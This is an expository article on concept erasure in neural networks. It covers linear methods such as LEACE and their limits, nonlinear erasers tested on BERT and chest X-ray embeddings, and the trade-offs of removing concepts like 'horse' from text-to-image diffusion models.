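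LEACE changes the data less because $x_2$ doesn't covary with the label. Replacing $x_1$ with a multiple of $x_2$ therefore doesn't make the label linearly predictable, and $0.6x_2$ is the best linear estimate of the original $x_1$. On a graph, both methods move every point horizontally. The orthogonal projection moves it to the vertical axis, while LEACE moves it to the slanted line $x_1 = 0.6x_2$, which is closer on average. LEACE is an oblique projection because the points don't move at right angles to that line. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point in a given subspace, but linear guardedness fixes only the direction that the map must send to zero, not the subspace it maps onto.

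Oblique projections can also make vectors longer. In some language models, applying LEACE at every layer made the activations grow until the computation broke down. Belrose and colleagues stopped the growth by mixing in enough of the orthogonal projection. This keeps the guarantee because any such mixture also sends the directions that must be erased to zero.

### Four points that LEACE can't change

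In another example, four equally common points, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, are labeled by the sign of $x_1 x_2$. The positive points, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, have mean $(0,0)$, and so do the two negative points. The covariance between the representation and the label is therefore already zero, so LEACE leaves every point unchanged, and multiplying the two coordinates still recovers the label every time.

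A human concept such as grammatical agreement could easily have this form. Suppose $x_1$ records whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, $x_2$ records the same for the verb, and the label is whether they agree. A network that stores the two facts separately can compute agreement in its later layers because they aren't linear, but LEACE would remove nothing.

The example also shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy. The linear rule "positive if $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 1" classifies three of the four points correctly, while a constant guess gets two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy isn't one. A classifier trained with log loss on these points would give each one a 50% chance of being positive. When researchers report that a linear classifier performs at chance after erasure, they usually mean a classifier trained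 this way.

The limit of linear erasure is clearest in a variant of LEACE for cases where every example's label is known, including when the eraser is applied. The variant shifts each class by a fixed amount so that the class centres coincide. This doesn't change the shape of each class. One class might still be more spread out than another, or split into two clumps, and a nonlinear predictor could use any such difference to tell the classes apart.

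### What linear erasure does to real models

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, a set of short online biographies labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. They took BERT's vector for each biography, erased gender, and trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to recover it. The classifier did no better than chance. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. Erasing gender lowered the accuracy of a profession classifier only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

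They also measured bias in the profession classifier, as the difference between how often it correctly identifies the profession of women and men who have a given job. Across all professions, the typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors. Linear guardedness only equalises the average vectors of men and women overall, so differences within a profession can remain when gender and profession are associated.

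Another experiment tested whether BERT relies on parts of speech by erasing them from one layer at a time and measuring how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. With INLP, the damage peaked at layer 6. With LEACE, erasure did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. INLP removes so many dimensions that its damage is hard to attribute to parts of speech, so a researcher using only INLP would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where BERT relies on them. Linear classifiers recover parts of speech best from layers earlier than 11, so the layer where a concept is easiest to read isn't necessarily the one where removing it does the most damage.

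They then erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several larger language models. Because erasing information from one layer changes the activations in all later layers, they fitted LEACE one layer at a time, passing the edited activations to the next layer before fitting it again. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier method that removes the same linear information with an orthogonal projection.

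| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the models depend on the directions that covary with parts of speech. It's less clear how much of the damage comes from losing the part-of-speech information itself. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only its grammatical categories could still have used those frequencies, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations too. The difference between LEACE and SAL supports this, since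 both remove all linear information about the part-of-speech label but SAL does far more damage.

### Why kernels didn't solve the problem

An obvious response to the four points is to give the eraser nonlinear features. Kernel methods map each representation into a much larger space, where the coordinates can include products and other combinations of the original ones, and then erase linearly in that space. Ravfogel and colleagues built a kernel version of R-LACE in 2022, and Shao and colleagues built one of SAL in 2023.

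If we add the product as a third coordinate, the four points become $(x_1, x_2, x_1x_2)$. The third coordinate covaries perfectly with the label, so LEACE sets it to zero. But the first two remain, and multiplying them still recovers the label. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, identify the general weakness of this approach, which is that linear erasure in the larger space protects only against predictors that are linear in that space. It would protect against all predictors if the mapped data were approximately Gaussian, because uncorrelated Gaussian variables are also independent, but nothing ensures that they are. In tests of kernel erasers, a predictor using a different kernel from the eraser's could often recover the label.

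Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that blocking every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could hold the label in an encrypted form that no practical predictor would find, so tests would suggest that the label was gone when it was still there.

### Matching whole distributions

Since equal means aren't enough, later methods try to make the full distribution of representations the same for every class. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measure the difference between two classes with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar examples are within each class and across the classes:

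$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from one class, $y$ and $y'$ come from the other, and $k$ measures similarity, falling from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. With the usual Gaussian $k$, the result is zero only if the two classes have identical distributions.

This measure does detect the label in the four-point example. If points that differ in one coordinate have similarity $q$, then opposite corners have similarity $q^2$, because the squared distance between them is twice as large. The average similarity is $(1 + q^2)/2$ within each class and $q$ between classes, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = (1-q)^2$, which is greater than zero.

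Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection that makes this discrepancy small, and the researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD worked best in a "cascaded" version that applies a form of LEACE first, because matching distributions alone left strong linear signals behind. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared it with FaRM and KRaM, which train a neural network to spread out the representations within each class until the classes are hard to tell apart. The table shows how well neural classifiers could predict gender and profession from BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios.

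| | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Chance | 53.5 | 33.5 |

LEACE removes a single dimension and leaves accuracy at predicting profession almost unchanged, but it only stops linear predictors from recovering gender. LEOPARD had to discard at least 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions to bring nonlinear predictors of gender close to chance. Evidence of gender therefore seems to be spread across much of the representation. The number of discarded dimensions probably overstates this spread, because a projection can only remove gender from a dimension by removing everything else in it too.

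These methods may also leave more information than the table suggests. Akbari and colleagues tested each eraser with several kinds of nonlinear predictor and reported the most successful. After erasure with the best earlier method, accuracy at predicting gender was still about 8 points above chance on unmodified BERT vectors, and 14 points above it on vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned to predict profession. On two sets of tweets, accuracy at predicting race was 9 to 13 points above chance. (The race labels record whether a tweet is in African-American or Standard American English, so the methods are erasing a style of writing there.) In Saillenfest and Lemberger's test, gender accuracy after KRaM was only 3 points above chance. The two groups may have used different versions of the methods, but the choice of predictors also matters.

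### Recent nonlinear erasers

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, addresses the weakness of earlier kernel methods by measuring dependence after erasure. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the strength of all the correlations that smooth nonlinear functions can find between the erased representation and the label. With a suitable kernel, the HSIC is zero only if the representation and the label are independent. Obliviator trains a small network to lower the HSIC, adjusts the result to make the information worth keeping easier to find, and repeats both steps. In their tests, this brought every predictor they tried close to chance.

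Obliviator could remove gender from the vectors of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model with only a mild loss of profession accuracy, if it was fitted using profession labels. The loss was much larger for BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects associations a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link between gender and profession in the world.

It reflects the eraser as well, as a method from October 2026 shows. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to turn each representation $X$ into an erased version, and a decoder to rebuild $X$ from the erased version and the label $C$. Training minimises

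$$\mathcal{L} = \|X - d(e(X), C)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(X), C)$$

where $e$ is the encoder, $d$ the decoder and $\lambda$ sets the weight of erasure against accurate rebuilding. The decoder receives the label separately, so the encoder has no reason to keep it. But the decoder can't rebuild $X$ without everything else, so the encoder has to keep the rest. Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased version is fully independent of the label, then no other eraser of this kind could keep more information.

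On BERT's vectors, their method reduced gender accuracy to about 56% while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, they measured Obliviator's profession accuracy at 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. All three results come from the same vectors, so the additional 13 to 18 points lost were due to Obliviator, not BERT. A better eraser may exist, so the measured loss in profession accuracy is only an upper limit on how closely a model ties gender to profession. This is a new preprint, and the method's inventors made the comparison themselves. The 56% gender accuracy is also slightly above chance if the most common gender makes up 53.5% of the data, as it does in Saillenfest and Lemberger's copy.

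The proof describes an ideal result that training may not reach. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the representation, which is clearly not true of gender in biographies. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues linked a four-way label to one of three hidden quantities and varied the strength of the link. At every strength, a nonlinear classifier stayed at chance on the label, and the two unrelated quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable. The linked quantity became steadily harder to recover as the link grew stronger, because removing the label meant also removing the information they shared.

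### Labels and correlated features

Erasing a label may not remove the concept that the label names. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that methods like INLP often remove something else. A classifier trained to predict gender will use any feature that helps. Even if the gender features alone would give perfect accuracy, the classifier can usually separate the classes by a wider margin if it also puts some weight on a correlated feature, such as an interest in nursing. The direction it finds therefore mixes the two. Removing that direction takes out part of the nursing information and leaves part of the gender information, so the next classifier finds another mixture. After enough rounds, the process may destroy features that have nothing to do with gender itself.

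LEACE works directly from covariances, so it doesn't need repeated rounds. It still has the same underlying problem, because the covariance with the gender label includes everything that differs on average between the men and women in the data. A nursing feature that is more common among the women contributes to it in the same way as a gender feature. LEACE has no information about which features people would count as part of the concept. A different collection of biographies could give a different direction for the same human category, so a concept boundary found through erasure may depend on the dataset.

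### What a clean linear erasure implies about a concept

LEACE succeeds on the data used to fit it whatever the labels are. The last section's argument that a successful unlearning run is more informative than a failed one, because the model's structure has to allow it, therefore doesn't apply. If we labeled each biography by whether the person's surname has an even number of letters, LEACE would make that label linearly unpredictable too. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE guarantees by construction that a linear probe performs at chance on the fitting data, but this guarantee doesn't automatically extend to new data. Success on new data is a better sign that the eraser works, but it still isn't evidence that the network has the concept.

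LEACE removes at most $k-1$ dimensions for a label with $k$ classes, however complicated the concept is. For a label with two classes, that means at most one dimension. Removing gender from BERT with a single dimension therefore shows only that one direction contains the difference between the two classes' average representations, not that BERT represents gender as a single direction.

The side effects of erasure are more informative because the formula doesn't fix them in advance, so they can differ between concepts. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use them to measure how much two concepts overlap. They erase one concept with LEACE and record how much worse a probe becomes at predicting the other. This captures only overlap that is linear and present in the labelled data.

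Testing nonlinear predictors after linear erasure also helps show how the network encodes a concept. If strong nonlinear predictors all fail on new data, the network probably encoded the label as little more than a shift in the average. This seems unlikely for gender in BERT, given how many dimensions LEOPARD had to discard. If the nonlinear predictors succeed, the concept has a more complicated shape than a direction, but that doesn't mean it is foreign to the network. In the agreement example, the network encodes the two facts a grammarian would use and combines them in the same way. Linear erasure fails there only because the answer depends on both facts at once.

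## Can one concept be erased when it overlaps with another?

Removing gender from biographies can also remove information about profession, because men and women in the data tend to have different jobs. Concepts can also overlap inside a network if it represents them with similar activations, as it might for horses and donkeys even if they rarely appear in the same picture. Researchers have recently proved a limit on erasure for each kind of overlap. Either limit could reflect facts about the world, how one network happened to learn, or a mismatch between the network's concepts and human ones.

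### What one label gives away about another

Suppose a hospital wants to share embeddings of its chest X-rays, the vectors that a trained network computes from the images, so that others can build detectors for collapsed lungs. Some of the X-rays also show a chest tube, which reveals treatment that the hospital wants to hide. But doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the two labels usually occur together. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, by He and colleagues, examines what erasure can achieve here.

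Let $T$ be 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and $Z$ be 1 for patients with a tube. The strength of the association is

$$\beta = P(T=1 \mid Z=1) - P(T=1 \mid Z=0)$$

If 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, and 20% of those without one do, then $\beta$ is 0.6.

Anyone who knows the diagnosis can already make a good guess about the tube. To measure how good, He and colleagues use the AUROC, which is the chance that a random patient with a tube gets a higher score than a random patient without one, counting ties as half. Guessing at random gives 0.5. Now score patients by diagnosis alone, and write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ for the two probabilities in the definition of $\beta$. The tube patient wins if only that patient has a collapsed lung, and the two tie if their diagnoses match, so

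$$\text{AUROC} = \pi_1(1-\pi_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi_1\pi_0 + (1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\beta}{2}$$

For a negative association, reversing the scores gives the same result with $|\beta|$ in place of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.6$, guessing from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.8. No eraser can change this, because the guess doesn't use the embeddings.

He and colleagues call $\tfrac{1}{2} + |\beta|/2$ a ceiling because no attacker can exceed it using the diagnosis alone. An attacker who does exceed it must be getting extra information from the embeddings, but one who falls short may still be getting some and using the diagnosis badly. The more direct test is whether the attacker can detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

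### Why global and within-task erasure conflict

LEACE makes the average embedding the same for patients with and without a tube across the whole population, a property called global linear guardedness. The hospital would rather have these averages match among patients who share a diagnosis, which is called within-task linear guardedness. He et al. prove that if the tube and diagnosis labels are associated, an embedding can't have both properties and still carry a linear signal about the diagnosis.

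The proof is short. Take any linear score computed from the embedding. Under within-task guardedness, its average depends only on the diagnosis, so call it $g_1$ for patients with a collapsed lung and $g_0$ for the rest. The average among patients with $Z = z$ is then $g_0 + \pi_z(g_1 - g_0)$, and the difference between patients with and without a tube is

$$\beta\,(g_1 - g_0)$$

Global guardedness requires this to be zero. Since $\beta$ isn't zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, and the score has the same average for sick and healthy lungs.

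We might suspect that the network is to blame for mixing up tubes and collapsed lungs. To see that it isn't, imagine an embedding that keeps them perfectly separate, with $T$ as its first number and $Z$ as its second. Half the patients have a tube, and $\beta$ is 0.6 as before. LEACE makes the second number constant and changes the first to $T - 0.6(Z - 0.5)$, which takes these values:

| | Tube | No tube |
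|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The average is 0.5 with or without a tube, so global guardedness holds. But among patients with a collapsed lung, everyone with a tube has a value of 0.7 and everyone without one has 1.3. A linear predictor can therefore detect the tube perfectly if it is also given the diagnosis, but can't detect it otherwise. Erasure has also reduced the distance between treated collapsed lungs and healthy ones from 1 to 0.4.

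The theorem applies to every representation, and $\beta$ depends only on the patients' labels, so the same conflict arises even in a network with exactly the concepts a radiologist would choose.

Stronger erasers, including nonlinear ones, would face the same conflict even if they worked perfectly. If an embedding is fully independent of $Z$ but still informative about $T$, anyone who knows $T$ can learn something about $Z$ from it.

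If the task label $T$ and the concept $Z$ are not associated, the conflict disappears, but erasing $Z$ globally still doesn't guarantee that it is erased among examples with the same $T$. For example, if $T$ and $Z$ are independent fair coin flips, an embedding that records only whether they match is independent of $Z$, but anyone who also knows $T$ can work out $Z$ exactly.

### SPLINCE and TC-LEACE

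SPLINCE, by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, protects the task by keeping the covariance with the task label unchanged while removing all covariance with the sensitive label. This is possible unless the two covariances point in the same direction. But SPLINCE is still designed for global guardedness, so by the theorem it must leave a linear signal about the sensitive label within the task. For a two-class label, it also discards the same single direction as LEACE, so a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after either method. In He and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the retrained linear models differed by at most 0.009.

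TC-LEACE, a task-conditional version of LEACE by He and colleagues, instead does without global guardedness. It removes the covariance between the embeddings and the sensitive label within each task group. For two-class labels, this removes at most two directions. The hospital needs both labels to fit the eraser, but can then apply one fixed formula to every embedding, including those of patients whose diagnosis it doesn't know.

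In the example above, TC-LEACE leaves the diagnosis unchanged and replaces the tube label with $0.2 + 0.6T$. This is the probability of a tube given the diagnosis, which is 0.8 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0.2 for the others. The embedding still predicts tubes, but only as well as the diagnosis does.

### Chest X-rays and faces

He et al. tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of the 1,423 that show a chest tube, 1,253 also show a collapsed lung. This gives a $\beta$ of about 0.77 and a ceiling of 0.886. The table shows AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The attacker used either a linear or a nonlinear classifier, whichever did better on validation data, except where the table is marked "linear".

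| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding tubes among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting collapsed lungs, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting collapsed lungs, nonlinear | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker can still do much better than chance at telling which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. A hospital would miss this and conclude that the embeddings were safe to share if it relied on two other checks: the attacker with only the embedding stays below the ceiling, and a linear probe on the fitting data scores exactly 0.5.

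LEACE also makes the linear detector much worse at detecting collapsed lungs. Before LEACE, it detected treated cases better than untreated ones (0.949 against 0.886), probably because it partly relied on the tube. After LEACE, it detects treated cases worse than untreated ones (0.614 against 0.808), which is the shift in the worked example. TC-LEACE avoids about three quarters of the overall loss and leaks about as much within each diagnosis as LEACE does.

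Some of the remaining leakage comes from applying an eraser to patients it was not fitted on. To separate this from the effect the theorem describes, He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the embeddings to be released. A linear attacker then scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. So the conflict exists, but its effect is fairly small for linear attackers. Most of what an attacker can find within a diagnosis is nonlinear, and neither method is designed to remove that.

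Post-hoc orthogonalization, a cruder method, can make the sensitive label easier to recover. It predicts the embedding from that label and subtracts the prediction. Because tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together, this also subtracts part of the difference between diagnoses, by an amount that depends on whether the patient had a tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear attacker's AUROC for detecting a tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944.

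He and colleagues had only one pair of medical labels, and only about 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung. To test a wider range of associations, they used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They chose 85 pairs of labels, treated one label in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive, and ran four networks on the pictures. $|\beta|$ ranged from 0 to 0.684.

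After LEACE, the average AUROC within the task was still between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the network. Nonlinear attackers again account for most of this. With embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, a linear attacker given the task label reached only 0.579 on average, and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. The theorem explains why the linear part grows with $\beta$, but not why the scores are high overall.

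TC-LEACE helped mainly with strongly associated pairs. A linear task detector loses accuracy mostly when it compares people who differ in the sensitive label. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of that loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs. Its advantage across all 85 pairs didn't pass the significance test He and colleagues had planned in advance, which isn't surprising because most of the pairs were only weakly associated.

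### Removing a concept from an image generator

Researchers have also tried to remove concepts from models that generate pictures from text. They usually call this concept erasure, although many of the methods change the model's weights and so count as unlearning. Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, and cross-attention layers use them to steer the denoiser, the part of the network that removes the noise.

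Unified Concept Editing (UCE) shows how damage to a neighbouring concept can arise. It edits the matrices that bring prompt embeddings into the cross-attention layers. If $M_0$ is an original matrix, UCE chooses the new matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in \text{target}} \|M c_i - M_0 c_i^{*}\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{keep}} \|M c_j - M_0 c_j\|^2$$

where $c_i$ is the embedding of a concept to remove, such as "horse", $c_i^{*}$ is a neutral replacement, and each $c_j$ is the embedding of a concept to keep. The solution is a compromise, like a regression line that passes near the points but not through them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove that the compromise can disturb the concepts on the keep list. If "donkey" is correlated enough with "horse", the edit moves the output for "donkey" at least some fraction $\lambda$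 as far as the output for "horse", and $\lambda$ grows with the correlation.

Editing methods other than UCE can avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues' method allows only edits that leave $M c_j = M_0 c_j$ exactly for every concept on the keep list. It can still erase the target as long as the target's embedding isn't a linear combination of the protected ones. They report that it removes objects and styles about as well as the best earlier methods, or better, and does less harm to other concepts.

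### A bound for any method

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, claim a limit that no method can escape. They run the model on many prompts and record the activations in one cross-attention layer at one denoising step. The activations from all prompts that produce a horse form the horse region $\mathcal{R}_{\text{horse}}$. They widen each concept's region by a margin $\rho$, written $\mathcal{R}^{(\rho)}$, and define the overlap coefficient of a target concept $u$ as the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

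$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} \mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

Nobody can compute these volumes in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from samples. They take 50 prompts per concept and find the target's nearest neighbours among ten candidates. They measure the share of the target's activations that lie within a typical within-concept distance of an activation from one of these neighbours. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the estimate is 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

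Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still produces the target. Let $\gamma$ be a limit on how far the edit moves activations, on average, for prompts about other concepts. The bound is

$$\gamma \;\geq\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The constant $L$ comes from the smoothness assumption that moving an activation by a distance $d$ changes the probability of producing a concept by at most $L d$. After erasure, a prompt that always gave a horse must give one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so its activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The bound follows if a share $\kappa$ of the other concepts' prompts have activations that lie in the overlap and move just as far.

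Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ at about 0.174 by varying prompts in the original model. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, erasing horse would then require moving the activations for other concepts by at least 4.4 on average, and erasing castle would require at least 1.5. In a test with horse as the target, the activations for related animals (pony, donkey and deer) moved further than those for castles and cars. The TRUST method, for example, moved the activations for related animals by 8.8 on average and those for castles and cars by 3.1, compared with 15.8 for horse itself.

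The bound is weaker than it looks because it applies to how far activations move, not to how much worse the pictures get. Smoothness limits how much a picture can change when activations move a given distance, but it doesn't guarantee that the picture changes at all. An edit could in principle move the activations for "donkey" a long way in directions that don't affect pictures of donkeys.

The proof also assumes that at least a share $\kappa$ of prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap, an assumption stated only in the appendix. But $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, and the two shares can be very different. Wang and colleagues use 65 concepts in their main experiments, and seven of the other 64 are neighbours of horse. If all the prompts about those seven fell in the overlap and no others did, the share of prompts about other concepts in the overlap would be 11%, not 81%.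 The bound would then be about seven times too high.

Another step depends on the assumption that activations near the target region move as far as those inside it. Zhang and colleagues' method is a counterexample in principle, because if all of a prompt's embeddings are on the keep list, the edited network processes that prompt exactly as it did before, however close the prompt's activations are to those of a horse prompt.

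The smoothness assumption also limits what can overlap, because the activation of a prompt that never produces a horse must be at least $1/L$ away from that of any prompt that always does. Prompts with nearly identical activations must therefore produce horses at similar rates. This describes prompts for mares better than prompts for donkeys. It's unclear how the margin $\rho$ compares with $1/L$, because Wang and colleagues estimate the overlap with a different measure of distance.

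### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the trade-off is common in practice, whatever the status of the theorem. They used thirteen methods to remove each of the five targets from Stable Diffusion v1.4. To test whether the model could still produce a target, they wrote indirect prompts that describe its typical setting without naming it, such as a jockey at a racetrack. To test whether the edit had damaged neighbouring concepts, they prompted the model for those concepts and used CLIP to label the pictures. Neighbour preservation is the edited model's accuracy on these concepts as a share of the original model's.

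The table shows averages in percent for eleven of the methods. Before unlearning, 58.7% of indirect prompts produced the target.

| Method | Indirect recovery | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|
| SLD | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| SAFREE | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| UCE | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SalUn | 12.8 | 58.4 |
| EraseDiff | 17.4 | 73.4 |
| ESD | 20.9 | 80.6 |
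| SEOT | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| SAeUron (four targets) | 27.6 | 59.0 |

STEREO and SEOT look like opposite ends of a trade-off. STEREO trains against adversarial prompts designed to bring the target back, and suppresses everything those prompts have in common. This nearly eliminates indirect recovery but severely damages the neighbours. SEOT adjusts the prompt's embedding while the model generates the image, which spares the neighbours, but the target still returns about a quarter of the time. Averaged over the targets, no method both suppressed the target in more than 90% of direct prompts and preserved more than 80% of the neighbours. The other two methods, CPE and TRUST, preserved 71.9% and 76.4% of the neighbours.

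But SLD and RECE beat STEREO on both measures, so the concepts' overlap can't have made most of STEREO's damage unavoidable. Wang and colleagues argue that STEREO operates close to their bound, because the $L$ they infer from its results is nearly the same for all five targets. This is hard to accept because, in their figures for cat, AdvUnlearn removed the concept more thoroughly than STEREO (no indirect recovery, compared with 7%) yet moved the neighbours' activations less than half as far. Both results can fit the bound only if $L$ differs between the two edited models, and then we can't infer much from STEREO's $L$ about the damage other methods must cause.

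The damage grows with the estimated $\kappa$. STEREO's neighbour preservation fell steadily from 32.0% for castle to 1.8% for dog. Wang and colleagues also tested four methods on five more targets with $\kappa$ between 0.37 and 0.83. Average preservation fell again as $\kappa$ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The choice of method made a much bigger difference. On car, the most entangled of the five, preservation ranged from 16.0% with STEREO to 78.7% with EraseDiff.

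### Mares, foals and donkeys

Damage to a neighbour counts as a failure in these scores, but many of the neighbours are examples of the target. For dog, they are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A developer who wanted a model that couldn't draw dogs would want it to lose all of them. For that developer, STEREO's 1.8% is close to perfect, and ESD's 93.5% means the model still draws labradors almost as well as before.

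The apparent successes have the same problem. ESD on "snake" is one of the few cases with both strong erasure and high preservation, and the neighbours there include the cobra, the python and the rattlesnake. When asked for a snake, the edited model rarely draws something that CLIP labels "snake", but it keeps 81.3% of its ability to draw particular kinds of snake, so it hasn't lost the concept in the ordinary sense.

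Four of the seven neighbours of horse (mare, pony, stallion and foal) are horses by any ordinary definition, and the other three (donkey, zebra and mule) are not. Mare alone overlaps with 78% of the horse samples. Adding pony raises the figure to 81%, and the other five neighbours add nothing. The high $\kappa$ for horse is therefore what we would expect if the model's concept of a horse included mares and ponies, as the human one does. It doesn't depend on the model confusing horses with other animals.

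The overlap between donkeys and horses is harder to explain. Donkeys overlap with 41% of the horse samples, slightly more than foals do (38%), even though people count a foal as a horse and a donkey as a different animal. The model's activations therefore don't follow the human boundary exactly. However, the difference is small, there were only 50 prompts per concept, and donkeys look very much like horses.

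Erasing "horse" from an image model can also damage its pictures of donkeys. Wang and colleagues show examples of this with the erasure method STEREO. They give no separate score for donkeys, but their average for seven related concepts allows a rough check. A method that removed exactly the human concept would lose the four kinds of horse (mare, pony, stallion and foal) and keep the other three animals (donkey, zebra and mule), for a score of 43%. STEREO scored 14.7%. Even if that score came entirely from donkeys, zebras and mules, they would average only 34%, so STEREO must have damaged animals that people don't call horses.

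STEREO also cut the model's ability to draw unrelated controls, such as cacti and jellyfish, to 27%, so that result doesn't show that the model mixes up donkeys and horses. SalUn is a better test, since it kept 92% of its accuracy on the controls. It scored 39.4% on the neighbours of horse, close to the 43% that a clean removal would give. But it could have reached the same average by keeping some mares and losing some donkeys. Separate scores for each animal would show whether it did.

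Some indirect recovery also reflects which things occur together in the world. Jockeys ride horses, so a model that has learned what a horse race looks like has learned a good deal about horses. Wang and colleagues had no reference model trained without pictures of horses, so it's unclear what such a model would draw when asked for a jockey at a racetrack.

### Overlap that changes with the model

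Overlap depends on more than the concepts themselves, since it varies both between models and within one model. Castle has an overlap of 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 but 0.72 in SDXL, a later model. Within v1.4, castle's overlap is 0.77 at an earlier denoising step, when the picture is less settled, and ranges from 0 to 0.39 across six layers. The ranking of the targets by overlap is more stable than the values.

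The amount of overlap also differs between text encoders. SDXL uses CLIP to encode prompts, and in CLIP's embeddings nine of ten concepts, all but castle, overlap completely with their neighbours. In SDXL's denoiser, only three of the ten overlap on the same test. FLUX, a newer image generator, uses a text encoder called T5, where the estimated overlap is zero for all five main targets. The nearest concepts in T5 were sensible, such as puppy for dog, but none was close enough to count as a neighbour. The estimate is automatically zero in that case, so it doesn't show that the concepts are well separated.

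In FLUX, erasing a concept also damaged its neighbours, even though the text encoder showed no measured overlap. ESD suppressed dogs in 75% to 78% of direct prompts in all three generators. Preservation of dog's neighbours was 93.5% in Stable Diffusion v1.4, 77.1% in SDXL and 35.6% in FLUX, while FLUX kept about 97% of its accuracy on unrelated concepts. Since the neighbours are all dogs, the low score may mean that ESD came closest to removing the human concept of a dog in FLUX. Wang and colleagues couldn't measure $\kappa$ inside FLUX's denoiser, because their estimate was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots.

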